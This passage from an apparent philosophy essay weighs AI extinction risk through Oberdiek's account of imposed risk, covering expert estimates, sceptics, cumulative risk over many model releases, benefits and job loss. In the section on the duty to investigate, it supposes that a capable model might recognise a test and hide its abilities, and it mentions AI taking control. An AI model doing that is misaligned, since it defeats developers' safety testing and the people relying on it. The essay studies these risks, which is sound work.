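How much safety people have lost depends on the size of the risk, and other insiders besides Hubinger think it is large. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

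Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyberattack, if nobody took further measures against them. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so the figure is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction.

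Sceptics doubt the motives and beliefs behind such warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies faced with regulation talk instead about many possible future dangers. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, looks to the ideologies of the technology world to explain the warnings.

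A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that an estimate is wrong, but we learn less from the number of insiders who share it, particularly if they all learned to think about AI from the same people. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the opposite tendency in posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), where he wrote that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

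One of Coxon's posts had 24 million views, so for many people the risk from AI is no longer a pure risk. Someone who loses sleep or abandons a medical degree after reading the post has suffered material harm. Oberdiek's account matters most for people who have never heard of the danger.

Nobody has frequency data on human extinction, so Oberdiek has to rely on what a reasonable person would estimate. But informed people disagree, and the two figures in the table differ by a factor of about 25. His rule about the gravest description doesn't obviously settle the disagreement, because both of the miner's death rates were accurate, whereas at most one of these estimates can be right.

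Oberdiek's duty to investigate before acting is more demanding. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use. A clever enough model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. If so, a developer can test as carefully as current methods allow and still have no good reason to believe that the risk is small, whereas Oberdiek's driver could at least check his brakes. Häggström, who puts the risk in double digits, concludes that developers must show it to be small before they release a model.

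Evidence can also suggest a danger that does not exist. Before the first test of a nuclear bomb in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and thought it very unlikely, though their report called for further work. The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Hardly anyone outside the project knew about the worry, so the test imposed something close to a pure risk on the whole world.

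The physicists were in much the same position as Beth with her blank cartridge. It is hard to believe that a farmer in Kenya lost any safe options that morning, yet the physicists plainly needed a good reason to go ahead. If it turns out that today's AI models could never have taken control, the people who released them will have been in the same position.

### Many developers and many releases

Suppose a competitor would have released an equally dangerous model a month later if OpenAI had held back its own. OpenAI could defend its release by saying that Ana would have had much the same options either way. This excuse is a particular problem for Oberdiek because he measures loss against the options a person would otherwise have had. If two neighbours each hide a trap on the lake path, removing only one trap leaves the path closed, so each neighbour can claim to have taken nothing from her.

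Häggström lists the thought that someone else will do it anyway among the likely motives of AI companies, and he insists that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it. If two neighbours each set a trap on the same path, Oberdiek could say that each needs a justification because either trap would have closed the path by itself. That is surely right, but it judges each trap by what it would have done alone, even though the other trap would have closed the path anyway.

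Other developers often add to the danger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it should also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then fall to about 82% after ten releases, 67% after twenty and 49% after 35. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry only about a one in 1,700 risk.

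The calculation treats the releases as independent, which they may not be. If every developer relies on the same safety method, one flaw in it could make all their models dangerous, and if there is no flaw they may all be safe. Thirty harmless releases would then be some evidence that the method works, and the total risk would grow more slowly. This evidence would be weaker if later models were much more capable than those thirty.

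Ana's long-term plans depend on the total risk from all the companies' models. If she starts training as a surgeon, she has to survive every company's model releases over the next ten years. Each company might truthfully tell her that its own model barely affects her chances.

### Options that AI adds, and jobs it removes

AI also gives people new options, and it might make some old ones safer. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because humanity faces other threats that AI might help counter. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to the chance of extinction this century but removes three by preventing other disasters. Ana's thirty-year plans are then safer, so overall she has lost nothing.

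Oberdiek need not accept this way of counting. If Ana's neighbour sets a trap on the lake path but builds her a bridge to an island, he still owes her a justification for the trap. The bridge may be part of that justification, since the contractualist test lets her weigh her gains against her losses. But the bridge is a poor justification if he could have built it without setting the trap. Likewise, the benefits of AI do less to justify a dangerous release if developers could provide most of them more safely by waiting.

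AI could also remove options by taking people's jobs. Häggström expects it to cause havoc in every part of the labour market even if it never threatens anyone's life, and Saeri and colleagues list inequality and unemployment as a separate risk. Unlike extinction risk, job loss affects some careers much more than others. An illustrator who can no longer find paid work has lost an option, whatever the chance of extinction. But drawing for a living has become unprofitable rather than unsafe, so Oberdiek's argument about danger doesn't apply. Her case is closer to that of the family farmer in Wall's *Autonomy and Options*, who loses his living to competitors. If she has a complaint, it is probably about how societies share the gains and losses from AI, and it would be just as strong if AI posed no danger to anyone's life.
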